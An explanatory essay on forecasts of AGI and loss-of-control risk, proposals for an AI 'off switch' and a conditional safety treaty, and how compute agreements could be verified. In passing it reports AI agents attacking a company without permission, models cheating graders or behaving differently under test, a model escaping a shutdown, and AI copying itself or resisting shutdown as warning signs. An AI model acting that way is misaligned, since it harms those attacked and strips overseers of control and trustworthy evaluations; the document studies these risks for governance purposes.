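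### What the forecasters were asked

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the predictions of experts with those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert put the date at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047.

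The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. This estimate is rough, because medians from separate questions need not multiply exactly. The question also concerns AGI, not superintelligence, and does not cover whether people would keep control.

The institute had asked about extinction in a 2022 tournament. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly converged. These figures predate the release of ChatGPT and leave out any permanent loss of control that people survive.

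Bengio and colleagues report another pilot study, which asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When the question assumed that AI already outperformed people on month-long research projects, the estimate was 18%, apparently among the superforecasters. If so, much of their doubt was about whether AI would reach that level.

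The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described four paths for AI progress to 2030 and judged all four plausible. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, or slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did. It might continue steadily, like the growth in computing power on a chip, or speed up, like DNA sequencing. Only on the last path would AI match or surpass people at cognitive tasks by 2030, though it would still mostly lag behind them at physical ones.

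Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. According to the United Nations panel, the best score on the test's first three tiers had reached 88% in 2026. The comparison is loose, because the sets of problems may differ and Epoch AI, which runs the test, later corrected errors in 42% of its problems. But in September QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that its median expert is probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. That is a reason to move forecast dates for AGI earlier, though results on a mathematics test are not enough to determine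 by how much.

### Why the dates are decades apart

Forecasts of when AI could replace human workers can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts in 2023. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast a year earlier. Others were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and their combined answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The researchers may have interpreted "task" and "occupation" differently, or they may never have worked out a date before being asked.

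Forecasters who rely on trends also have to choose which trend to use. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person half an hour, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months. A working month is about 160 hours, or 320 times as long, so agents would reach month-long tasks after a little over eight doublings, which would take nearly five years at that rate. The United Nations panel puts the doubling time since October 2024 at 4.6 months, which would shorten the wait to just over three years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

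But these choices move the date by only a couple of years. A forecaster who expects 2050 or later instead of 2030 must doubt that success at long software tasks would soon spread to everything else. One reason for doubt is that the tasks in the tests are tidier than real work. Another is that an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. An agent that needed to get five such tasks right in a row would succeed only about a third of the time.

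Money and materials could also run short. Developers have been increasing the computing power for their largest training runs about fivefold each year, which would multiply it roughly 3,000 times in five more years. Bengio and colleagues think this growth is technically feasible until around 2030, but the next generation of models may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each to train, and investors could lose patience.

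However, AI may speed up its own development. Forecasters who expect this give earlier dates than those who expect slow experiments and scarce chips to hold researchers back. On one set of research tasks, AI agents beat human engineers when both had two hours but did worse when both had eight. The United Nations panel notes that models have improved since then, so these results are a lower bound on what AI can now do.

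### The missing military forecast

The 2026 assessments and forecasts contain much less on decisive military advantage. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, and the International AI Safety Report covers the use of AI by criminals and terrorists but has no chapter on one state's dominance over others. Surveys of AI researchers usually cover extinction or the arrival of human-level AI.

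The question is also hard to answer, because much of the relevant knowledge about submarines, radar and command networks is secret, and AI researchers are not experts in it. Any answer would be hard to check, since a state might have a decisive advantage and never use it, or believe that it had one and be wrong.

Forecasters could still ask narrower questions, such as whether a navy will be able to track all of a rival's missile submarines at once by 2040. For now, readers have to rely on arguments like Fearon's about the difficulty of a disarming strike. These are good reasons for a low estimate, but nobody has turned them into a tested forecast.

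### The sceptics' case

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the fullest sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, because companies must turn new methods into products and people must then reorganise their work around them. As the United Nations panel also notes, electricity reached factories decades before it clearly raised productivity, because owners first had to redesign the factories.

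Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence can grow into power without limit. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They compare powerful AI systems with people who have AI tools, which makes the gap smaller than it would be with unaided humans. Kapoor helped write the International AI Safety Report and Narayanan advised on it, so its caution about the likelihood of disaster did not come only from people who fear one.

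Some economic evidence supports them. The United Nations panel cites Danish data showing almost no effect of AI on employment, hours or wages. Its lowest forecast is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. Medical AI that matches doctors in a study often takes three to five more years to reach ordinary clinics.

Other evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. In one laboratory experiment, a model designed to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, although changing one's vote is very different from acting against one's interests. An AI company can also use its newest model in its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or factories to change. Developers reportedly already use AI to produce 75% of their new code. If the danger begins inside such a company,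 slow adoption elsewhere offers limited protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that research has bottlenecks too, since experiments take time and results are often ambiguous.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and he thinks machines must also learn how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that such models are unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that he rejected claims in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

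ARC-AGI-3, a test that bears directly on Marcus's point, puts an AI system into unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included features designed by OpenAI. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI. Even the lower score makes it hard to argue that these systems cannot deal with novelty, though the difference between the scores shows how much still depends on the software around the model.

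LeCun's objection holds up better, because puzzles on a screen don't test skill in a kitchen or a shipyard. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, but on benchmarks models sometimes memorise published answers or behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither LeCun's argument nor Marcus's is a reason to think superintelligence is impossible. Both men could be right about today's systems, but their objections might have little bearing on those of 2040 if developers find a better method. The United Nations panel thinks the field is already moving towards models of the world.

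### Why counting cannot settle it

Nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, because no superintelligence has been built. Forecasters can use comparisons instead, but their answer depends largely on which ones they choose. No earlier invention has wiped out humanity, which suggests a tiny risk, but many animals have fared badly after meeting a more intelligent species, which suggests a large one.

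Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using crater counts and physics, but forecasters of AI disasters have no equivalent of either and so report personal judgements.

Researchers can at least monitor warning signs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking whether models can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software that runs them, and how often they do so. Tracking these signs could show whether the danger is growing, but estimating the probability of disaster would also require knowing how often such signs lead to one.

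Surveys replace these missing counts with opinions, which vary with the wording of the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other researchers gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second figure should have been lower, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. The choice of average also matters, since a minority of very high answers raised the mean for the first question to 16%.

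The form of the answer can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely human extinction was, typical answers were a few percent if people wrote a percentage, but less than one in a million if they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Estimates of "loss of control" also depend on what the term means. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that researchers often leave "control" undefined, and argues that people could lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. Someone who counts such cases should give a higher figure than someone who counts only those where an AI system takes control.

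Survey results also depend on who answers. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. Suppose 40% of those who answer a survey see a serious danger but only 20% of the others do. With a 15% response rate, the true share would be 23%. A survey could equally understate concern if worried researchers were too busy to reply.

Many forecasters have something at stake. A company that predicts superintelligence soon may attract investors and staff, and one that dismisses the danger may avoid regulation. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute have both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that treats AI as a leading global risk. LeCun left Meta to found a company that builds the kind of AI he recommends. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but because of them, counting the famous names on each side is almost useless as evidence.

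There is also no obvious group of experts to trust instead. AI researchers know how the systems work but have no special training in forecasting, and their forecasts for several recent benchmarks were too cautious. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting events like this one over several decades. Bets can't reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect.

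### Neither established nor negligible

The evidence has not established either danger. Nobody has built superintelligence, the two scientific assessments do not conclude that it would escape control, and there is no good forecast of military dominance. But the evidence does not justify calling the dangers negligible either. Anna, who is fairly sceptical, gives superintelligence a 40% chance by 2050. To put the total chance of permanent loss of control below one in a thousand, she would have to believe there is less than a one in 400 chance that all the remaining steps will happen. Someone might be that confident, but would need a strong argument for it.

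The one candidate for such an argument about the military danger is the difficulty of a disarming strike. The comparable argument about loss of control is that people could always switch the system off in time, but the errors OpenAI made in July weaken it. On present evidence, it is therefore reasonable to consider loss of control more likely, though a different view of nuclear deterrence could reverse the order.

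Sceptics can object that this reasoning makes too much of ignorance, since many imagined catastrophes are hard to rule out and governments rightly ignore most of them. AI differs from most of these because wealthy companies are trying to build the systems in question, and researchers have already observed some of the behaviour that would make them dangerous. That is enough to take the possibility seriously, but not to establish whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

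Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the opposite criticism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they consider it a mistake to treat its behaviour as an open question. In their view, nobody needs past cases to predict this, just as nobody needs them to predict that a chess champion will beat an amateur. Their confidence depends on the assumption that engineers will fail to make such a system care about what people want. If methods for doing this that work on today's models also work on much more capable ones, the chess comparison fails, because the system would not be working against people.

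## The off switch and the conditional treaty: preparing before the danger is certain

A government that cannot tell whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 20% has a weak case for either banning advanced AI or ignoring the danger. Two proposals from 2025 would let governments prepare for a halt without imposing one now. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if they decide to. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would require audits of the largest AI models and impose a pause only if the auditors found an unacceptable risk.

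### The off switch

Barnett and Scher would prefer a halt, but they saw too little political support for one, so they mainly ask governments to keep the option open. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would be able to stop all dangerous AI development and use, for decades if necessary.

Chips are the most practical place to start, because few companies can make them and large collections are hard to hide. Governments would have to locate the chips, monitor what their owners do with them, and give someone the legal power to close a project. They would also need several independent ways to shut down each data centre, in case one method failed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out technical measures that would make a coordinated halt possible. Barnett and Scher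 mention a switch that works only inside the United States as an example of a minimal first version.

The off switch could be used for anything from closing one project to stopping all dangerous AI work. A full halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow, then a moratorium until researchers had good reason to think work could safely resume. The United States could pause alone and use its lead to negotiate if it were far enough ahead, but if its lead were small, China would have to stop at the same time.

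Barnett and Scher leave open what should trigger the switch. A false alarm would be expensive, but if governments act too late, "humanity loses". Possible warnings include a small disaster or an AI system that slowly gathers resources, but officials may disagree about how alarming such evidence is. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without anyone's permission, and no government ordered a general halt.

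### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that first proposed the treaty in *TIME* in November 2024. The proposal drew on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in the journal *Science*. These are promises that take effect if an AI model shows a particular dangerous ability. The nonprofit's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* described the trigger as getting "too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would judge when the risk had become unacceptable, according to the nonprofit's *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

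Under the system described in the March 2025 paper, the institutes would choose a compute threshold, and any developer training a model above it would have to accept audits during training. Public auditors would examine the model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided the model posed an unacceptable risk, the state where the developer was based would have to make it pause.

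Scholefield and colleagues think governments could start some of this without a treaty by requiring security and governance audits, making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, and collecting reports of incidents in which AI did harm. Devices that let inspectors track chips and monitor their use need more research. Developers would have to accept audits from the day the treaty took effect, and only the pause would depend on the auditors' findings.

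Safety institutes may get deep access only to models from their own country. They would then have to accept each other's results, so the United States, for example, would rely on a Chinese assessment of a Chinese model. In early 2025 China had no official national institute for this work, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but inspecting a data centre is easier than agreeing on whether a model is too dangerous.

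### The irreversibility effect

The economic argument for keeping options open comes from studies of forests and rivers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible investments. According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), they found that delaying can be best when future benefits are uncertain and the investor may learn more about them, even if delay has a cost. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

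The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the effect with a forest whose owner can clear it for farmland now or later. In a version with invented numbers, farmland is worth 30 over the first ten years and 70 after that. The forest is worth 10 over the first ten years. After that, there is a 40% chance that its plants turn out to be medically useful, which would make it worth 200, and a 60% chance that it is worth 10. The owner will know which by the end of the ten years.

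| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 30 + 70 | 100 |
| Keep it for ever | 10 + 40% of 200 + 60% of 10 | 96 |
| Keep it now and decide in ten years | 10 + 40% of 200 + 60% of 70 | 132 |

An owner who compared only the first two rows would clear the forest. Waiting is worth 32 more, even to an owner who isn't cautious by temperament, because the owner can then keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. But if ten years brought no new information, waiting could yield at most 96, and the owner should clear the forest now.

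Building a superintelligence is like clearing the forest, since it might be irreversible. The off switch is closer to a case in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986), where the irreversible mistake is failing to act. A town that pollutes a lake can build a treatment plant, then go back to polluting if it learns that the lake was never in danger. But if it builds nothing and the lake passes a critical point, a plant built later may not bring the trout back. The town may not know beforehand when that point will come.

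The comparison depends on whether governments will learn more in time. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions that states might first keep open the option of a shutdown. It advises against this and favours immediate prohibition, because its drafters are not confident that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late. If they are right, an option to act on later evidence would be of little use.

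The irreversibility effect also does not determine how much governments should spend. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting for information mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. The 1974 results apply to all-or-nothing choices or to benefits that rise in proportion to the investment, whereas governments can choose how many inspectors to hire. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect usually holds for choices of degree too, but *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when people are very unwilling to give up consumption at one time for more at another.

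### When preparation is worth its cost

A simple rule shows what a government must believe in order to justify preparing. Let *p* be the chance of the danger, *H* the harm it would do, *q* the share of that harm that preparation would avert on average, and *c* the cost of preparing. Without preparation the expected loss is *pH*. With preparation it is *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Preparation is therefore worthwhile if

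*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, *H* must be more than 1,000 times *c*. The table shows the multiple for other values of *p* and *q*.

| Chance of the danger (*p*) | Preparation averts 1% | Averts 10% | Averts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

*q* matters as much as *p*, but forecasters argue mostly about *p*, and nobody has a good estimate of *q*. The value of *q* depends on the chance that inspectors notice the danger, that governments believe them, and that a halt then works.

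If preparation cost $10 billion, an invented figure, *H* would have to exceed $10 trillion at *p* = 1% and *q* = 10%. That is less than a tenth of the world's annual economic output. However, direct costs such as inspectors' salaries may be smaller than the expected cost of a mistaken halt. If having an off switch created a 5% chance of a mistaken halt that cost $1 trillion, the expected cost would rise by $50 billion to $60 billion, and *H* would have to exceed $60 trillion.

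### Waiting for a warning

The rule compares preparing with never preparing, but a government can also wait for convincing evidence. It will then be ready in time only if the evidence arrives early enough to build verification before the danger. If verification takes three years to build and the evidence arrives one year before the danger, the government will be ready two years late.

| Time to build the checks | Warning 1 year ahead | Warning 3 years ahead | Warning 5 years ahead |
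|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | just in time | 2 years to spare | 4 years to spare |
| 3 years | 2 years late | just in time | 2 years to spare |
| 6 years | 5 years late | 3 years late | 1 year late |

If all three warning times are equally likely, waiting fails one time in three if the checks take three years to build, and every time if they take six. A government that did four of the six years' work in advance and left the rest until the warning would be late only one time in three. It should therefore begin with whatever takes longest. Barnett and Scher say researchers still have to work out which parts of an off switch need an early start, but engineers have tried to estimate how long some of the checks would take to build.

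There may be very little warning. The TIME article argued that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind today's language models, might make AGI possible within a few months of training.

Waiting also saves money if the danger never appears. Let *f* be the chance that the warning comes too late. If warnings come only when the danger is real, and late preparation averts nothing, preparing now is better than waiting when

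*p* × *f* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

With *p* at 1%, *q* at 10% and *f* at one third, *H* must be about 3,000 times *c*, instead of 1,000. So if governments have a good chance of a timely warning, the case for starting early is weaker than the simple rule suggests.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

The rule for preparing has a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A man in the street could demand your wallet and threaten to destroy a thousand planets if you refuse. Even if you thought it almost impossible that he could do it, he could keep adding planets until the expected loss outweighed the value of your wallet. Similarly, anyone who sets *H* high enough can use the rule to justify spending any sum on any imagined danger. The rule could even justify opposing preparation, because a halt might prevent AI from stopping some still greater catastrophe.

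One safeguard is to cap *H*. If a government counts the harm as $100 trillion, less than a year of the world's output, and gives no weight to future generations, the $60 billion in the earlier example is worth spending if *p* is above 0.6%. A sceptic who puts the chance of permanent loss of control at 2% should then agree to prepare, while one who puts it at one in 10,000 should refuse. If preparation averted only 1% of the harm, *p* would have to be above 6%. The argument therefore doesn't need astronomical numbers, but it does need a probability that people have some reason to believe.

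### The costs of delay

Stopping AI research may also do irreversible harm. If a pause delayed the discovery of a cancer drug by five years, patients whom the drug would have saved would die in the meantime. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where governments that act early spend money they can't recover, and governments that act late allow warming they can't reverse. When both choices are irreversible, governments have to compare the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

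This objection counts much more against a halt than against preparing for one. Patients lose nothing while officials draw up a register of chips. But the two are hard to separate politically. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats the conclusion that people should develop an off switch and probably use it for a long halt. A government that wanted the option but opposed the halt might fear that it was funding the first step towards one.

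An expiry date might reassure it. Any pause would end after, say, a year unless the member states voted to extend it. Scholefield and colleagues do not list such a rule among their provisions, and it would be risky, because a deadlocked vote would let AI development resume even if nobody had solved the problem that prompted the pause.

### Power over the switch

Barnett and Scher admit that someone might use an off switch for authoritarian ends. Whoever controlled it could find a pretext to shut down a rival's AI and leave their own running, and hackers or a misaligned AI system might interfere with it. They think the risk would be lower if the switch were carefully designed, with several states enforcing the same obligations on everyone. They also argue that the likely alternative is worse, because a state that won the race to superintelligence could impose a halt on its own terms. Still,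 they rate the off switch's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium, no lower than their rating for today's light regulation.

How well an off switch works depends on how many governments must agree to use it. Suppose five governments each recognise a real emergency 90% of the time and support an unjustified halt 10% of the time. If any one of them could order a halt alone, the chance of an unjustified halt would be 41%. If all five had to agree, that chance would be almost zero, but they would act in only 59% of real emergencies. If three had to agree, they would act in 99% of real emergencies and order an unjustified halt less than 1% of the time.

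These figures assume that the five judge independently, but allies often do not. Great powers also dislike submitting to majority votes. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block action, so a country might be able to protect its own developer even if that developer had caused the emergency. If the US government held the switch, as Barnett and Scher allow, China would have little reason to consider it a shared safeguard.

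Some treaty proposals would let a joint international laboratory build more powerful models than anyone else is allowed to build. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption. This seems wise, since an organisation that could stop everyone else's work while continuing its own would be dangerous even if its founders meant well.

### False assurance

The conditional treaty relies on tests that cannot prove a model safe. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the result, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Tests may also make a model look more dangerous than it is, since a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon.

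Even a weak audit reduces the danger if people do not rely on it too much. If one in 20 large models is dangerous, and auditors catch 70% of the dangerous ones without rejecting any harmless ones, the chance that an approved model is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.6%. But if approval led people to take four times as much risk with each model, they would be worse off than with no audits.

Scholefield and colleagues would therefore combine tests with checks on security and management. Institutes could also ask for a "safety case", in which the developer must argue from evidence that the risk is below an agreed level. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core. There is no comparable figure for AI, and developers do not yet understand their models well enough to show they had met one.

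An off switch can also give false assurance. When OpenAI tried to shut down a model on its own computers in July 2026, it at first overlooked one version. Rehearsals would reveal some such gaps, and Barnett and Scher suggest joint exercises between countries' cyber and defence agencies.

### The wrong proxy

TIME reported that Yann LeCun has compared worrying about superintelligence to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". Rules for jet engines written in 1920 would probably have regulated propellers, and AI rules based on compute could likewise regulate the wrong thing. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the compute used in a model's initial training, or also the compute used in its later training and use.

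Any compute threshold governments choose may soon be out of date, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed might fall by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take less than 3 × 10²¹ two years later. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could do that much arithmetic in about a month at full speed.

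Some proposals would have states review the threshold once a year, and others every couple of months. With 60-fold annual progress, the threshold could become 60 times too high between yearly reviews, while a review every two months would keep the error to about a factor of two. But each reduction brings more computers under the rules, and eventually inspectors could not watch them all. Barnett and Scher concede that compute may not remain a useful means of control. The alternatives are hard to measure, since nobody has an objective scale for the quality of training data or the design of a model.

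Governments could reduce the risk by putting general duties in a treaty and leaving numerical limits to later protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. They could also first fund things that would be useful under several different sets of rules, such as trained inspectors, incident reports and secure ways to share evidence. An aviation authority founded in 1920, before turbojets existed, would have had experienced crash investigators by the time turbojets arrived.

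## The Oxford verification report of 2025: what could be checked, and how soon

How early governments must start preparing depends on which checks engineers can build and how long they would need. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines both questions. Its main conclusion is that within a few years, states that made a serious effort could probably verify compliance with rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, without learning each other's secrets. The paper's 27 authors include Aaron Scher, Miles Brundage and Corin Katzke, and several are from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. Not all of them agree with every claim.

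### Assumptions and findings

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions for verification. They assume that developers can spread the training of one large model over many small data centres at little extra cost, so inspectors can't just watch the biggest buildings. They also assume that better algorithms may soon get much more out of the same chips, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. A method that works under these conditions should also work in easier ones.

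Two other assumptions are more hopeful. Harack and colleagues expect advanced AI to keep depending on specialised chips, and they assume governments want verification enough to pay for it and let inspectors in. Without that political will, they say, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable.

The Oxford verification report of 2025 sorts possible agreements into five families and judges how well states could verify each. It splits the last family, regulation, because data centres and weapons present very different problems.

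| Agreement | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate some misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting a dangerous computation and responding | No | Maybe |
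| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and running models | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI in weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most agreements that states could verify today resemble older ones. When Western European countries pooled coal and steel in the 1950s, for example, each member could see what the others were doing through their joint institutions. Even familiar agreements can fail because states distrust each other. When the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear weapons, the Pakistani government worried that Washington might use the technology to disable them. Agreements to restrain superintelligence would fall mostly under emergencies and regulation, where states have much less experience.

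Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, including rules for data centres if they first invested heavily in equipment. They also find that detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would face technical and political barriers, and that research and policy work now could make later verification cheaper and less threatening to national security.

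None of these findings is about superintelligence. Harack and colleagues mostly write about large-scale AI, and use "systemically risky AI" for systems that could create extraordinary dangers for several states. One agreement they describe would ban such systems outside a single joint project, partly to prevent war and partly to reduce the risk of losing control. They call "superintelligence" "more speculative" than "frontier AI", but avoid both terms because they think such terms mainly suit other fields, such as domestic regulation, or concern technical and philosophical claims more than political effects. Avoiding "superintelligence" has a practical advantage, because inspectors can check a rule about chips or training runs even if nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, though somebody still has to work out which rules would prevent it.

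### Why inspectors would measure compute

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a company could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy of a file. Compute requires chips, which are easier to control because they are physical objects.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for using compute as a proxy. Compute is necessary, because frontier models take huge amounts of it to train. That amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, growing about a millionfold. Compute is detectable, because large clusters of chips fill large buildings. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip but cannot take back a published idea. It is quantifiable, because engineers can measure a chip's speed and memory. It is concentrated, because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced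 AI chips.

Most of these reasons explain why compute is convenient to check. Only one, that compute is necessary, connects it with danger, and only loosely. Two training runs of the same size might produce one model that accepts correction and another that has learned to cheat its grader, as some of OpenAI's models had before the July 2026 attack. Both runs would use the same number of operations, so counting operations reveals nothing about a model's goals.

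Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's ability, because better algorithms, more time to reason and access to software tools can make a model more capable. Some dangerous work also needs little compute. According to Harack and colleagues, the largest models take tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, but someone with a copy of an openly available model can make small changes to it for a few thousand dollars. They think it is nearly impossible to govern these changes fully once such copies have spread. The best gaming chips are also almost as capable as specialised AI chips, so a treaty that ignored them would leave a gap.

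Baker, Kulp and colleagues accept a similar limit in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from researchers at RAND and elsewhere. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They also point out that proving a model took fewer than a certain number of operations is a separate task from showing that the number is related to the danger.

The simplest way to use compute would be a reporting system. In a version the UN Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible. But it would mainly reveal who was training large models and where, and a developer might avoid it by renting chips in a country outside the system.

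Harack and colleagues want inspectors to check the data, the code and the finished model, as well as count chips. Inspectors can do this if they can trust the hardware's records, because every training run takes place on hardware.

### One training run, from declaration to answer

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and forbids training on instructions for making nerve gas. A company in one country wants to train a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within the limit. Inspectors from a rival country want proof that the company is keeping both rules, but the company doesn't want them to see its data, code or model. The numbers and rules are invented, but the steps follow the main scheme in the Oxford report.

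**Inspection.** Before training begins, experts from both countries examine the data centre and check that its equipment matches the agreed design. They make it hard to open a machine unnoticed, and install cameras and other sensors that can detect tampering without reading what the chips are computing. Inspectors return when the company replaces equipment, and sometimes at random.

**Declaration.** The company writes a training plan containing the data, the algorithms, the settings and the model's starting point. It keeps the plan secret but gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to it, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the plan. Nobody can work out the plan from the string, but if the company later changed even one word of the plan, the string would no longer match.

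During training, small devices on the data centre's network produce commitments to the traffic passing through them and send these to the inspectors. Recording all traffic between individual chips would be impractical, so the devices might record only what enters and leaves each "pod", a group of dozens or hundreds of chips that work together. Nvidia sells a rack with 72 chips, and the company would need about 139 such racks. The devices do one narrow task and can use older, simpler chips, which the two countries could examine or even manufacture together.

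Some leading AI chips offer an alternative called confidential computing, which can confirm what code a chip has run while keeping the data hidden. Harack and colleagues suggest using both methods at once, because a cheat would then have to defeat two separate systems.

**Testing.** The company sends its full records, encrypted, to a data centre, preferably in a neutral third country, that both countries have inspected and continue to monitor. Nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. The computers there first recalculate the commitments. If they match the ones the inspectors already hold, the company has sent the same files that it used in training. The computers then run the inspectors' tests, such as counting operations and searching the data for instructions on nerve gas.

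They can also check whether the declared data and code produced the model. Suppose the records divide the run into 1,000 stretches, each with a saved copy of the model at its beginning and end. The computers repeat a stretch of training from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next. If the company had faked 20 stretches, repeating 100 chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 88% of the time, and if it had faked 50, over 99% of the time. The company must commit to its records before anyone chooses the stretches, or it could fake only those that nobody was going to repeat.

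This would still take a lot of computing. Repeating a tenth of the run would occupy 1,000 chips for 60 days, and a neutral data centre might have many runs to check. Hardware noise may also make the results differ slightly from the originals, so inspectors would have to allow for this without letting cheating go undetected.

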